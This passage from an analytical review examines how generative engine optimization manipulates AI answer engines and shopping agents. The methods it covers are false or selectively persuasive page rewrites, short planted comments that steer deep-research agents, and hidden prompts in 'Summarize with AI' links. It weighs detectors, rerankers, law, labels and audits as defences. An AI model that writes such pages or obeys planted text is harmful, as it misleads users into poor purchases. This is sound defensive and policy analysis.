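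They also report that Granite Guardian sometimes made results worse. With Llama 4 Scout as the reader, results worsened for 74 questions and improved for 57. They attribute the worsening to the filter removing passages that contradicted the false claim. But the filter removed only about 17 of some 2,780 passages, too few to account for most of these changes, so variation between runs is a likelier cause.

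C-GEO Guard, the researchers' own detector, is a small model trained on 293 false rewrites, with honest rewrites and ordinary text for contrast. It turns each passage into a list of numbers and blocks the passage if that list is close to the average for a known type of attack. It blocked 10.3% of passages when the false page was present and 2.2% when the honest rewrite was. The accuracy of answers based on honest pages hardly changed.

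The detector has learned how false rewrites tend to look rather than which claims are true. When GPT-5.5 wrote the false pages from the same instructions, the detector still cut attack success from 55.7% to 22.1%, but it also lowered the accuracy of answers based on honest rewrites from 86.8% to 82.6%. When the instructions were written independently and did not require the page to repeat the false claim, attack success fell only from 50.6% to 34.4%. The researchers did not test the detector against an attacker who knew about it.

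### Changing how the reader uses its sources

Developers can train a reader model to treat retrieved text as information and ignore any commands in it. Several recent models do resist planted instructions, but they still accept persuasive claims, which contain no commands. Warnings in the prompt have also done little. When shopping agents were told to ignore a product's position, most of its effect remained. SafeGEO's best prompt, which made models list the evidence before ranking products, still let many unsuitable ones through.

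Li, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation*, tested a warning about manipulated sources on five recent models. They attacked the models with pages rewritten by seven GEO methods that are supposed to preserve the facts, and counted an attack as successful if the answer used the rewritten page as a source. The warning reduced the average success rate only from 50.3% to 47.0%, and a perplexity filter left it at 50.0%. The warning worked best on GPT-5.5, where success fell from 45.5% to 36.4%, but that model also made much less use of ordinary pages.

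The researchers' own defence, GEO Defender, cut the average success rate to 6.2%. It combines a reranker, trained to place original pages above their rewritten versions, with a set of notes for the reader model on which signs of manipulation to look for and when not to be suspicious. Another model writes these notes by comparing cases where the defence worked with cases where it failed. On GPT-5.5, either part alone cut the success rate to about 10%. The defence also worked against four rewriting methods that the researchers had not used to build it.

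These results show that a model can recognize pages rewritten for GEO, but not that it can recognize manipulation. The reranker learned to demote rewritten pages that stated the same facts as the originals. A coffee machine maker who used AutoGEO to tidy an accurate page would look just like the attackers in this test. The researchers measured how much the answers still used "benign" pages, but nobody had rewritten those pages for the test, so the measure doesn't capture the demotion of accurate rewritten pages. The 50.3% also includes pages that the models would have used without any rewriting.

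### Why truthful persuasion is the hard case

None of these defences works well against the coffee machine page that is accurate but mentions the loud pump only in its last line. The facts match the specifications, other pages confirm them, and a persuasion detector would probably find no persuasive technique strong enough to flag. The page may still lead a model to choose the wrong machine for someone with a sleeping baby.

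Martinez distinguishes optimization from manipulation by truthfulness, preserved meaning, disclosure and the absence of hidden instructions. A filter that reads only the page can check only for hidden instructions. Checking truthfulness requires facts from outside the page, checking preserved meaning requires the original wording, and checking disclosure requires knowing who paid. A careful seller would also use the features that make the page persuasive, such as clear structure and relevant numbers, to inform a buyer.

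A stricter filter would therefore penalize good descriptions along with manipulative ones, and small sellers would probably lose the most. A famous brand may appear in an answer because the model already has information about it, while an unknown maker depends on its page. *一则AI推荐答案背后的信息博弈* (2026), a *Beijing Youth Daily* investigation, quotes an industry representative as saying that smaller and newer brands are among the keenest buyers of GEO services. They can't afford large advertising campaigns, and AI systems are less likely to mention them without that help.

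### Company policies and the law

Google's spam policies now cover attempts to manipulate AI answers in its search engine, according to *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard* (Southern, 2026). Southern cites Cornell Tech research on why this is hard to enforce at the source. In the attacks on deep-research agents, for example, about 13 words in a user's comment could be enough to manipulate an agent. Removing the whole page would also punish everyone else who had posted there.

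Hidden commands are easier to prohibit, because finding one is good evidence of intent. Wen, Zhang and colleagues cite a 2026 Microsoft report about "Summarize with AI" links that contained hidden prompts meant to make assistants recommend particular companies.

On 15 March 2026, China's consumer rights day, an exposé showed GEO agencies publishing advertorials, invented product tests and advice from fake experts in bulk for AI systems to find. AI systems recommended a smart bracelet that did not exist, and fake reviews influenced purchases of coffee machines. Three months later, the *Beijing Youth Daily* found that the trade had continued and that the publicity had made it better known. Firms that had once offered to influence models' answers now sold "source management" and more accurate brand recognition.

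The voluntary Chinese standards that followed cover visibility metrics, contracts with GEO firms, pricing and manipulation, according to Pentzek's *China Wrote The First GEO Rulebook After A TV Scandal* (2026).

Chinese law already applies to the clearest cases. Chen Bing and Zhu Jiayi (2026), competition law scholars at Nankai University, explain in a commentary for the business news outlet Yicai that invented rankings, scores and expert tests can break the country's advertising and unfair competition laws. Authorities may not have to prove that an AI system repeated the false claim or that a customer believed it. Showing that a seller unlawfully disrupted an answer engine is harder, because an engine that cites false information has not necessarily malfunctioned in the legal sense.

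They consider it unsettled how the rules apply to selective truth. A company might publish many posts, none of them clearly false, that together give a one-sided picture. An authority would have to judge whether the whole campaign was misleading and link it to the engine's answers. One answer would prove little, so they suggest testing the engine repeatedly over time and combining the results with records of what the company posted and when.

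They would divide responsibility according to what each party knew and controlled. A seller who orders invented rankings would usually bear the main responsibility, and a GEO firm that knowingly helps could also be liable. The answer engine could be liable for what it cites, but not automatically. Deleting the original posts may not be enough, because copies and cached pages can keep the claim in circulation.

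### Disclosure and outside audits

The text of a page may not reveal a commercial interest, so Wen, Zhang and colleagues want answer engines to disclose it in the answer. A label would appear when one of the answer's sources carries a clear commercial signal, such as an affiliate link, a sponsorship tag in the page's code or structured data about funding. They also want US regulators to extend the rules on labelling advertisements to AI answers.

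They also propose audits that researchers or regulators could run without access to an engine's internals. An auditor would put a fixed set of questions to several engines daily for two weeks and then weekly, recording the answers and sources. The auditor could then look for websites that suddenly gain influence and test how easily small changes shift the results. They estimate the cost at $50 to $300. In their own small test, they reworded 30 questions for seven OpenAI and Gemini models, and with the Gemini models every rewording changed the set of websites cited.

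They discuss the objection that labels would be unreliable. A broad rule would mark independent reviews as advertising, a narrow one would miss much of the paid content, and any label might make readers distrust accurate information. They reply that engines should label only the clearest cases, tell readers that a commercial link doesn't make a claim false, and test how people react to the labels.

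That reply deals with false alarms better than with missed cases, because sellers who want to hide their interest leave out sponsorship tags. The posts bought for $14 to promote PedoSAT carried no sign of payment, so this kind of label would have missed them. If labels also make people or models less likely to choose a product, as the "Sponsored" tag did with shopping agents, sellers have another reason to conceal payment. The researchers therefore also want engines to demote or exclude sources that hide a commercial interest, though engines would have to detect those sources first.

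Audits can reveal that a source has gained influence, but not who paid for it. It would help if sellers and GEO firms kept records of what they wrote, where they posted it and when, as Chen and Zhu propose. Investigators could then trace a campaign even if nothing in its text revealed it.
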